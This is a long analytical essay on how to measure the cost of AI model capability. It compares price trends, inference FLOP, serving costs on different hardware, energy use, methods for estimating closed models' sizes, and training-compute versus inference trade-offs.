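| Epoch AI | Price per token at many scores on six benchmarks | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost of pass on two mathematics benchmarks | 2024–2025 | 3 and 25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, good-value models | 2024–2025 | 5 to 12 |

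Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that newer models generate; they leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast; and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first reason applies mainly to reasoning models, which Epoch AI excluded. For other models, Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar rates. In the trend with the largest gap, the price per token fell by a factor of 400 a year and the cost of the run fell by a factor of 200. Epoch AI's data also contradict the second reason, since its fastest trends began after January 2024.

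The choice of score probably matters more. Epoch AI draws a separate trend line for each record score, including scores that models first reached only months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues fit one rate to strong and weak models together, which averages fast and slow declines. Prices for their highest-scoring group fell by a factor of 31 a year, close to Epoch AI's median of 50.

A buyer should use the price trend for the level of ability their work requires. The cost of sorting emails with a model may fall by less than half in a year, while the cost of answering expert-level science questions falls by more than 90%.

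### The best models cost more to run

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. In their example, inference gets 10 times cheaper but a small improvement in the highest score takes 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs 10 times as much.

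These rates come from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Reasoning models, which made answers much longer, also arrived during this period. The jump could be partly a one-time change.

Per-token prices for the most capable models have changed far less. Appenzeller noted that OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2024, the same as GPT-3 three years earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40.

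Higher spending accounts for part of the progress on benchmarks. Among good-value models on GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year on the overall trend, but only to 66% if the cost of running the benchmark stayed the same. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, most of the improvement remained after controlling for cost. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but seven is too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time.

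The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference costs will become a lasting burden. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes one of his essays as claiming that agents can complete longer tasks, but the dollar cost of those tasks may be growing even faster. Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

Ord thinks reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, helps mainly by teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs. He argues that each improvement therefore raises the cost of every answer, and that a developer can't spread this cost over many customers as it can the cost of training.

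Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In a chart that OpenAI published for o1, 100 times as much computation for inference raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is roughly half the first, Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

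Denain agrees that difficult new tasks often need long outputs and can be expensive at first, but he disputes that they stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell less than the token count did, by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 a year.

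From this and other evidence, Denain estimates very roughly that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower rate. He sets aside Epoch AI's own 2025 study as poor evidence on this question because it excluded reasoning models and developers may have trained their models to do well on its benchmarks.

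He also thinks the fall could slow. Models may need some minimum number of parameters to work well as general agents. Small models that learn from larger ones tend to be brittle, and they do better on benchmarks than in other work, so a benchmark can overstate how cheap a real task has become. Denain considers the factor of 10,000 weakly supported because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, the chart has few data points, and training methods have probably improved since.

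Ord and Denain can both be right about costs, because Ord looks at the cost of using the best models when they come out, and Denain looks at the cost of getting the same ability later. Suppose a task costs $1 with today's best model, the cost of using the best model rises fivefold each year, and the cost of a fixed ability falls sevenfold each year. In two years, the best model would cost $25 per task, and a model as good as today's best would cost about 2 cents.

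The burden Ord describes would then last for customers who always need the strongest model, such as companies competing to find security flaws first. A customer whose task stays the same would have to wait until the model costs less than the alternative. If a person can do Denain's $50,000 task for $1,000, the model becomes cheaper after about 20 months if its price falls tenfold a year, and after about 29 months if it falls fivefold a year.

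### What customers paid in 2026

Several companies publish the average price their customers pay per token. These averages fell more slowly than the price of a fixed capability, and sometimes rose.

*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The average price that American businesses paid fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. At that pace, the price would fall by a factor of about 3 in a year. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall both to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models. Between early August and September, frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% to 45%.

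Switching models can lower the average price a company pays even if every model's price stays the same. A company that splits its tokens evenly between a $2 model and a 20-cent model pays an average of $1.10. If it moves to using the $2 model for a quarter of its tokens and the 20-cent model for the rest, it pays 65 cents, also 41% less. A shift toward long agent sessions also lowers the average, because most of their input is read from the cache and billed at a low rate.

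Customers can also use falling prices to buy better models. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) reports that the average price fell from $10 to $2.50 per million tokens in the year to March 2025, a factor of 4. The average fell by a factor of only 2.2 the following year, if Ramp counted tokens the same way.

Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to many models. The table combines the monthly changes reported in Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with the August figure from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

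| Month in 2026 | Change in average price | Level (April = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| May | almost +20% | about 120 |
| June | flat | about 120 |
| July | −13.6% | about 104 |
| August | −23.2% | about 80 |

Woolf cites the October edition of Vercel's index, in which the average price was 43% of its April level. Unless Vercel revised its earlier figures, the average fell by almost half after August. OpenAI and Anthropic both lowered prices in September, but customers may also have switched models again.

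Vercel calculated that the average price would have stayed essentially flat in July if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the whole 13.6% fall came from switching. The average price of OpenAI's tokens fell to 58% of its June level because 85% of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, a very cheap model. The median team paid 2.9% less per token, but a quarter of teams paid over 30% less and another quarter paid at least 20% more.

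The average price can rise even while a cheap model gains share. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in May. The average price still rose by almost 20% that month, so the rest of the traffic must have become considerably more expensive per token.

Each series also covers different customers. The data company YipitData, which tracks large businesses that buy through cloud services as well as developers on OpenRouter, found that effective API prices fell only 6% in the first five months of 2026. Vercel values every request at the model developer's list price, so its average doesn't reflect negotiated discounts or cheaper hosts.

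Lower average prices have not reduced total spending. On Vercel's gateway, customers used 59% more tokens in July and spent 37% more. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending among Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October, though it grew only 1.65% that month.

Holding the mix of models constant, as Vercel did for July, removes the effect of switching between models, but it also removes most of the benefit of new models. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with the better Fable 5.1, customers got more capability for each token, but input and output prices stayed the same. To count that improvement, an analyst has to compare models at the same level of performance, which again requires choosing a benchmark and a score.

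## Measuring cost by the computation used in answering

Counting arithmetic operations instead of dollars removes margins, subsidies and discounts from a comparison. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, each answer still took the same number of FLOP, as it would have if OpenAI had launched the model at a loss. The 21 hosts of Kimi K3 charged blended prices that differed threefold, yet each token takes about 208 billion FLOP on any of them.

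Cost of pass divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. The same division works with operations in place of dollars:

> FLOP per solved task ≈ 2 × active parameters × (uncached input tokens + output tokens) ÷ success rate

The measure still reflects a model's size, the length of its answers and its reliability. In the earlier example, each solved task cost 20% less in dollars with Birch than with Alder, but took 80% fewer operations.

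Long texts need a second term, because the model compares each new token with all the text before it. Erdil gives the extra arithmetic:

> attention FLOP per token = 4 × layers × heads × head size × tokens of preceding text

Each layer performs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel. The head size is the length of the lists of numbers that a head works with. The factor of 4 comes from one multiplication and one addition to compare a query with a key, and another multiplication and addition to add up the values.

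### Two open models

Llama 3 70B is a dense model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers of 128 attention heads and uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Both models have a head size of 128. The table uses the published sizes, but its token counts and success rates are invented.

| | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 37 billion |
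| Uncached input tokens | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Success rate | 50% | 75% |
| FLOP per attempt, without attention | 420 trillion | 333 trillion |
| FLOP per solved task, without attention | 840 trillion | 444 trillion |
| FLOP per solved task, with attention | 864 trillion | 628 trillion |

Excluding attention, DeepSeek-V3 needs 47% fewer operations per solved task, even though it generates two and a half times as much output. Counting attention reduces the difference to 27%. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed list of numbers for each earlier token and computes attention directly on these lists when generating output. The lists have 512 entries instead of 128, so attention takes four times as much arithmetic.

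After about 5,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-V3 needs more FLOP for each output token than Llama does. At 68,000 tokens, the length of a typical request in the GitHub Copilot data, attention would take almost 15 times as much arithmetic as the parameters. For a coding agent, a count without the attention term would therefore miss most of the computation. (DeepSeek's later models avoid much of this by skipping most of the earlier text.)

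The count also depends on the provider's caching, because the formula includes only uncached input. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, most of the uncached input was old text that had dropped out of the cache. Excluding attention computation, those sessions took nearly four times as many FLOP as they would have with a perfect cache. To compare only the models, an analyst can count each new token once, as if the cache never expired.

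### Why operations differ in cost

A price per token is the computation per token multiplied by the cost per unit of computation and by the markup. Counting FLOP removes the markup, as intended, but also removes the cost per unit of computation, which differs between models even on identical chips.

Erdil calculated how a provider would serve the same two models on H100s rented at $2 an hour, with weights stored in 8 bits and a small model predicting upcoming tokens.

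| | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token, without attention | 140 billion | 74 billion |
| Memory needed for the weights | 70 gigabytes | 671 gigabytes |
| Chips sharing one copy of the model | 7 | 54 |
| Requests served at once | 136 | 247 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 107 | 116 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.27 | $1.10 |

DeepSeek-V3 needs about half as many FLOP per token as Llama but costs four times as much per token. A quintillion (10¹⁸) FLOP therefore costs about $1.90 with Llama and $14.90 with DeepSeek-V3. With DeepSeek-V3, each chip serves fewer than five requests, so it spends much of its time reading weights and exchanging data with other chips.

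These calculations assume fast service, and the gap can be much smaller at slower speeds. When DeepSeek served the model at about 21 tokens per second, with about 88 requests per chip, its output cost about 30 cents per million tokens. That is close to the calculated cost of serving Llama five times as fast. A FLOP count is therefore most misleading for a mixture-of-experts model when a provider has few customers or serves them quickly.

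Numerical precision also changes the cost without changing the number of operations. In a separate set of Erdil's calculations, storing the weights of Llama 3 70B in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the cost per token by two-thirds, because the chip had fewer bytes to read. An H100 can also carry out 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

With long texts, a model that needs more operations can be cheaper to run. After 100,000 tokens, the dense model Mistral Large 2 needs about 680 billion FLOP per output token, and DeepSeek-V3 needs about 1,670 billion. Yet Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3 is around six times cheaper at this length when speed doesn't matter.

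The difference comes from how much arithmetic a chip can do with each number it reads. In Mistral Large 2, groups of 12 heads share the same stored keys and values, so the chip performs about 12 operations per byte. An H100 could perform about 295 in the time it takes to read that byte, so it uses only about 4% of its arithmetic capacity during this step, however many customers it serves. In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 heads share the same compressed numbers, so the chip does far more arithmetic for each byte. The extra operations add little to the cost because the chip would otherwise have been waiting for data.

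### The Efficiency Misnomer

Researchers at Google raised this objection before language models became a large business. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) argued that no single cost indicator is sufficient. It compared the three most common indicators (parameters, FLOP and speed) and found that they can rank the same models differently.

In one experiment, researchers enlarged a small Vision Transformer, a model that classifies images, either by adding layers or by making its layers wider. A version with 48 layers and a much wider version with fewer layers had similar FLOP and parameter counts. The deeper model was clearly the better choice by those measures, but it was no longer clearly better when the researchers measured speed. A chip has to compute layers one after another but can do much of the work within a wide layer in parallel.

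Among published image models, the EfficientNet family had the best accuracy for a given number of FLOP, while Swin Transformers had the best accuracy at a given measured speed. EfficientNet's developers used an automatic search that aimed for low FLOP. If FLOP became the standard measure of cost for language models, developers would have a similar reason to cut operations even where that saves no time or money.

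Dehghani and colleagues also warned that mixture-of-experts models gain less speed than their FLOP counts suggest, because sending tokens to different experts takes time and makes batching harder. Splitting large tables of weights into smaller ones can remove 75% of the operations and still be slower on a GPU.

The FLOP count is a much better measure of cost within one family of models. In another test, the researchers cut images into larger pieces, so the same Vision Transformer had fewer tokens to process. The FLOP per image fell by a factor of 84 and the processing time by a factor of 65, while the number of parameters rose by 10%. FLOP are therefore a reasonable way to compare, for example, two effort settings of one language model, which differ mainly in the number of tokens.

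They advised reporting all available indicators and limiting any claim of efficiency to the exact setup tested. *The Framework Tax* (2023) similarly warns that in language processing, FLOP and parameter counts often fail to predict how efficiently a model runs in practice.

### Idealized runtime

Another approach is to time every model on the same machine with the same software. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues presented this method at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, in *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*, and call the resulting time the *idealized runtime*.

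Their formula treats reading and writing separately:

> runtime = time to read the prompt + (output tokens − 1) × time per output token

The formula subtracts one from the number of output tokens because reading the prompt produces the first one. The researchers build a copy of the model with the right architecture but random weights, since the values of the weights don't affect the speed. To measure the reading time, they run the copy on Nvidia A100 chips with prompts of different lengths and generate a single token each time. They then generate up to 64 tokens and fit a straight line to the additional time. The measurements take less than two hours for most models, and the researchers can then use the formula to estimate the runtime of a whole benchmark without running it.

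Narayanan and colleagues applied the method to ten models from 2022. They also timed several models through the companies' APIs and kept the fastest of repeated trials, to exclude delays from busy servers. The table applies their results to a 512-token prompt and a 64-token answer.

| Model | Parameters | Seconds through the API | Seconds on the standard machine | Chips used | Chip-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
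| OpenAI davinci (GPT-3) | 175 billion | 1.9 | 5.3 | 8 | 42 |
| AI21 J1-Jumbo | 178 billion | 2.9 | 4.2 | 8 | 34 |
| Anthropic v4-s3 | 52 billion | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4 | 14 |
| AI21 J1-Grande | 17 billion | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Through the APIs, OpenAI's davinci took half as long to answer as an Anthropic model less than a third of its size. On equal hardware, davinci took 50% longer and used three times as many chip-seconds. Narayanan and colleagues found that davinci was among the most efficient models on all four benchmarks by raw API runtime but on none by idealized runtime, because its advantage came from OpenAI's hardware and software.

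J1-Jumbo and davinci, also in the table, have almost the same number of parameters and so need almost the same FLOP, but J1-Jumbo took a fifth less time, probably because it has 76 layers instead of 96. In other comparisons, FLOP and idealized cost ranked models in opposite orders. The open model YaLM needed fewer FLOP than BLOOM, but BLOOM sometimes had the lower idealized cost, partly because its developers had looked for an architecture that runs quickly for its number of operations.

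The formula predicts runtimes well. It explained more than 99.9% of the variation in runtime (an R² above 0.999) on the researchers' own machines, and between 91.6% and 99.7% through APIs, where other customers' requests interfere. But this fit shows only that the formula describes the time for one request on a given setup, not that the result matches a provider's cost.

The main gap is that Narayanan and colleagues timed one request at a time, whereas a commercial provider processes many together in a batch. For a single request, the chips read only about 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters per token, but for a large batch they read nearly all of them. Timing one request would therefore overstate how fast the model is, relative to a dense model, in a busy service. The published formula covers only dense models and prompts of fewer than about 10,000 tokens.

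The method requires the number of layers and the other dimensions of the model, but not access to its weights. The researchers left out ChatGPT because OpenAI had withheld its dimensions. The method could cover only the open-weight models among the leading models of 2026.

The choice of standard machine also affects the measured cost. Older V100 chips were cheaper per hour than A100s but made the models slower and more expensive to run, partly because the V100's smaller memory often doubled the number of chips needed. A mixture-of-experts model that runs well on 72 closely linked chips could run poorly on a standard machine with eight. SemiAnalysis's tests of open models come closer to a fair comparison of serving costs because they use full batches, current chips and a stated speed for each user.

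### Energy per answer

Energy use includes the energy needed to move data, which a FLOP count leaves out. Narayanan and colleagues estimate energy use by multiplying the idealized runtime by the number of chips and the power each chip draws.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) proposes a different measure for models that run on personal computers, which is accuracy on a set of tasks divided by power consumption. This ratio improved by a factor of 5.3 between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, which is the figure Gundlach and colleagues cite, and better chips contributed the remaining factor of about 1.7.

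Watts measure energy per second, so accuracy per watt can favour a slow machine. Suppose two computers answer equally well. One draws 100 watts for 10 seconds and uses 1,000 joules, and the other draws 50 watts for 30 seconds and uses 1,500. The second has twice the accuracy per watt but needs 50% more energy. Dividing joules per attempt by the success rate would avoid this problem and give a figure that is easier to interpret.

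Energy figures also change with software. Six weeks of software improvements cut the energy a B200 uses per token of DeepSeek V4 Pro from about 3.3 joules to 2, while the FLOP count stayed the same. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of running a chip, and outsiders can't measure the energy an API request uses either.

A more theoretical proposal, *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), combines the minimum energy that physics requires for computation with a definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. It sets bounds on possible efficiency but does not rank commercial models.

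### Models of unknown size

For a closed model, a customer can count the tokens and test the success rate but does not know the number of active parameters. Some analysts estimate a model's size from its price, but the estimate then includes the margin or subsidy that the FLOP count was supposed to remove. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, this method would have implied that the model had become 80% smaller that day.

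Speed is only slightly better evidence. Erdil's rule for dense models is that speed falls with the square root of size, so a model half as fast should have four times as many parameters. In his calculations, however, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B run at almost the same speed despite very different total and active parameter counts. A provider can also raise the speed by using more chips or guessing tokens ahead. Anthropic's fast mode runs Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service, so the rule could give a size estimate about one-sixth as large for the same model.

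A very high generation speed can rule out some model sizes. In Erdil's simplified model, a dense model with 70 billion parameters reaches at most 234 tokens per second on H100s without speculative decoding. A model that runs much faster under those conditions must be smaller or use only some of its parameters for each token. A low speed is weak evidence of a model's size, because the provider may have chosen to serve the model slowly to reduce costs.

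The time a model takes to read a prompt depends more directly on the amount of arithmetic, but the number of chips doing it is usually unknown. Claude Opus 5 takes about 0.22 seconds to read each additional 10,000 input tokens. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, that time corresponds to 88 billion active parameters on eight chips or 704 billion on 64.

Two studies from 2026 infer a model's size from what it has memorized. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asks models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model cannot work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so it has to store the answer. Earlier research suggests that each parameter holds about two to four bits of factual knowledge. Li fitted the relationship between accuracy and size on 93 open-weight models.

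When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third to three times the estimate. Li considers this method less precise than estimates from speed and price, which are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but it doesn't depend on the provider's hardware or margin.

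Estimating a model's size from its accuracy depends on how willing the model is to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of the questions correctly, and Opus 4.8 answered 61.9%. Li reports that accuracy rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in size, which would make Opus 4.8 only a sixth as large as Opus 4.6. But Li attributes much of the drop to more frequent refusals.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates a model's minimum size from how often it correctly predicts the next word in 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. The estimated minimums include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. In a test on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the minimums ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

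Both methods mainly reveal the total number of parameters, but the FLOP formula needs the active number. In Li's data, total size explained 67% of the variation in knowledge among mixture-of-experts models, and active size explained 41%. Opus 4.6 has about 500 billion parameters if Nikolić's minimum is 86% of the true size, and about 3.9 trillion if it is 11%. Kimi K3 uses just under 4% of its parameters per token, and a dense model uses all of them. Even at the smaller total, Opus 4.6 could use anywhere from about 20 billion to 500 billion parameters per token, a 25-fold range in FLOP. Without disclosure from the developers, a chart of FLOP per solved task can include closed models only with error bars that are often wider than the differences between the models.

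### Dollars per FLOP in the United States and China

Dividing dollars by operations could show whether some companies pay less for computation than others. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares American and Chinese developers this way, dividing estimated training cost by training compute for each of 18 models. Because the comparison uses training figures, it does not directly measure the cost of answering requests.

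The Chinese models cost an average of $2.41 per quintillion FLOP, and the American models cost $2.25. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.228). Du concludes that Chinese developers don't pay less for computation, and that better architecture explains why GPT-4.5 cost $340 million to train while DeepSeek-V3 cost only $5.4 million.

A real difference may not be statistically significant, especially in a sample of 18. Du's own example shows a large difference in cost per operation. GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at about 90 cents per quintillion, and DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ at about $1.64 per quintillion. DeepSeek-V3 cost 1.8 times as much per operation but 63 times less in total, because it used 115 times fewer operations.

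That rules out cheap computation as the explanation for this pair, but it doesn't establish that architecture was the cause. A developer can also save operations by training a smaller model or using less text, and the two models differ in ability. Du credits the mixture-of-experts design with an 18-fold reduction in computation per token. That figure is the ratio of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters to its active ones, so it compares the model with a dense one of 671 billion parameters. The saving relative to Llama 3 70B is less than twofold.

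DeepSeek has published both its model's size and its serving costs, which allows a similar comparison for inference. Fresh input cost about 14 cents per million tokens, or $1.90 per quintillion FLOP, not much more than training. Output cost about $4.10 per quintillion FLOP if one counts only the computation done with the model's parameters. Including attention to an average of about 5,000 earlier tokens roughly doubles the computation and lowers the cost to about $1.95 per quintillion. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their models' active parameter counts, which the calculation requires, so outsiders cannot compare the leading American and Chinese companies on this measure.

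### What buyers and researchers need

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers avoid measuring cost in dollars when they study which changes improve a model, because prices fall over time and large companies benefit from economies of scale. For buyers choosing a product, the paper holds that the dollar cost is what matters, so a fall in price is relevant to their decision.

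Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a chart that the French company Mistral published with its model Mixtral 8x22B. The chart used active parameters to represent cost, and it showed the earlier Mixtral 8x7B as about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B. But in June 2024 the host Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that Mistral chose the measure because it made its models look good next to dense ones.

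A buyer should indeed ignore the chart and look at the price, but the example also weakens the case for using active parameters in research. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters in total, so a host has to keep more than three times as many weights in memory as for Llama 2 13B. Part of Mixtral's higher price may reflect the cost of that memory. If so, active parameters would also mislead a researcher who wants to know which design is cheaper to serve. That researcher should instead compare chip time at equal speed on the same hardware.

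Sometimes comparing costs in dollars and in operations gives similar results. Kapoor and colleagues tested several programs that call a language model repeatedly to write code. The most expensive, LATS, cost over 50 times as much as a simple strategy of retrying with more random variation, and was no more accurate. Nearly all of the cost came from calls to the same model, GPT-4, so a cut in GPT-4's price would leave the ratio the same, and counting operations would give a similar ratio.

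For buyers, Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. *Efficient Agents* (2025) reports both, and calculates cost from the official input and output prices of May 2025.

An example in *AI Agents That Matter* shows why the counts need to be detailed. It compares two ways of answering questions about a novel: giving the model the whole book, or giving it only passages found by a search program. Searching cost half as much as giving the model the whole book when all the questions were in one request, as in the benchmark NovelQA. It cost less than a twentieth as much when the questions were sent separately, as a reader would send them, because the whole-book method then had to process the book again for every question.

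Cheap cache reads have since made repeated questions about the same book much less expensive. To update the comparison, an analyst would need separate counts of fresh input, cached input and output tokens. The same counts would be enough to calculate the FLOP for any open-weight model, excluding attention. Including attention would also require the length of the text at each step.

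## Training compute and training tokens as the axis

A chart can also set capability against the computation that went into training. It then shows how efficiently a developer turned training into capability, which is a different question from what an answer costs. The usual estimate is:

> training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula for a developer's total computing cost in Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, makes the difference visible:

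> total cost = (6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served) ÷ FLOP per dollar

The number of training tokens affects only the training cost. Training the same model on twice as much text doubles the training compute, but each answer still takes the same number of operations.

### Two models with equal training compute

The table compares a large model and a small one, both dense.

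| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 12.25 trillion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 20 | about 1,530 |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| FLOP per token when answering | 140 billion | 16 billion |

The two models used the same amount of training compute. The small model looks wasteful on an axis of training tokens because it was trained on 8.75 times as many, but it looks economical to run because a forward pass takes 8.75 times fewer operations.

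The two models should also be about equally capable. The large one has the proportions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022 while studying how to divide a training budget between size and data. That research produced a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

> loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ training tokens^0.28

The formula gives 1.94 for the large model and 1.95 for the small one. On a chart of capability against training compute, the two points would almost coincide, although the large model takes nearly nine times as much computation to run.

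### Why developers train small models for so long

The Chinchilla research led to a rule of thumb that training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The rule doesn't include the compute used to run the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added inference compute in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and looked for the model size that minimizes the total at a given loss.

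For example, if a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects customers to use 2 trillion tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text saves 17% of the total compute. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%.

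In the table, the small model would need about 26 trillion training tokens to match the large model's predicted loss, which takes 2.1 times as much training compute. It would then use 124 billion fewer FLOP for each token it processes for customers, so the compute saved would equal the extra training compute after about 5.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's service processed about 434 billion uncached tokens a day in early 2025 and would have reached that number in 12 days. A chart of training compute would still show the small model's developer as less than half as efficient as the large model's.

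The result depends heavily on the loss formula. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, one of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving, but more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicts. With the coefficients they fitted to all their runs, no realistic amount of text would let the 8-billion-parameter model match the 70-billion-parameter one. Applying those coefficients to a 70-billion-parameter model is also uncertain, because the runs included no model above 6 billion parameters.

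Developers have long gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Hao and Merrill's economic model cannot explain this choice, because they assume that extra text is useless without extra parameters, so the most profitable size is always the one that balances the two.

Long training also makes a model's size an unreliable guide to its training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 120 times the square of the parameter count, so size alone is enough to estimate it. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the table, that formula gives 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one seventy-seventh of the actual figure. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use parameter count as a stand-in for training compute and call it a very rough measure.

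### Computing more at answer time

A developer can also reach the same capability with less training by having the model compute more for each question, either by reasoning longer or by making several attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute to a tenth takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

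At the less favourable rate, a developer would have to raise training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The increase would reduce total compute only if customers would otherwise have used more than about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of inference.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, include repeated attempts in the choice of model size. The compute for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model pays for eight passes through one with 8 billion parameters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

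> 1 − (1 − p)^k

A small model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a 57% chance of solving it in eight attempts, which is better than a large model with a 50% chance on its single attempt. The small model's advantage shrinks if it fails on the same tasks every time, so Roberts and colleagues estimate how much difficulty varies between tasks.

Their calculations favour much smaller models, trained far longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests. The researchers trained some models of this kind, and these did better than Chinchilla-style ones at the same inference budget. But the evidence comes from simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers extrapolate from it to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The measure also counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, so a customer needs a reliable way to pick out the right answer.

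A chart that plots scores against training compute leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index at maximum effort than at low effort. Its training is the same in both cases, so the chart would show the two scores one above the other. A reader who saw only the higher score would credit training with an improvement that came partly from longer answers.

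### What a comparison of 809 models found

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

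The researchers converted each score Y to ln(Y / (1 − Y)) and estimated how it depended on training compute, release period and developer. Ten times as much compute raised the converted score by 0.79. They could then express any other advantage as a multiple of compute:

> equivalent compute factor = 10^(advantage in converted score ÷ 0.79)

Microsoft's models scored 1.41 higher on this scale than those of small developers with the same compute and release period. A small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match them. The corresponding factor for DeepSeek was 2.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from no advantage.

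Differences within companies were also large. After accounting for developer, period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. But among the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Better techniques mattered most for small models, which are also the cheapest to run.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Part of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from computation that the axis leaves out. Mertens and colleagues count the use of "teacher models" as part of a company's secret sauce. When a small model learns from a large teacher model through distillation, the formula includes the small model's training compute but not the teacher's.

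Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% figure is correct for the final training run, but a developer without BERT could not have achieved it.

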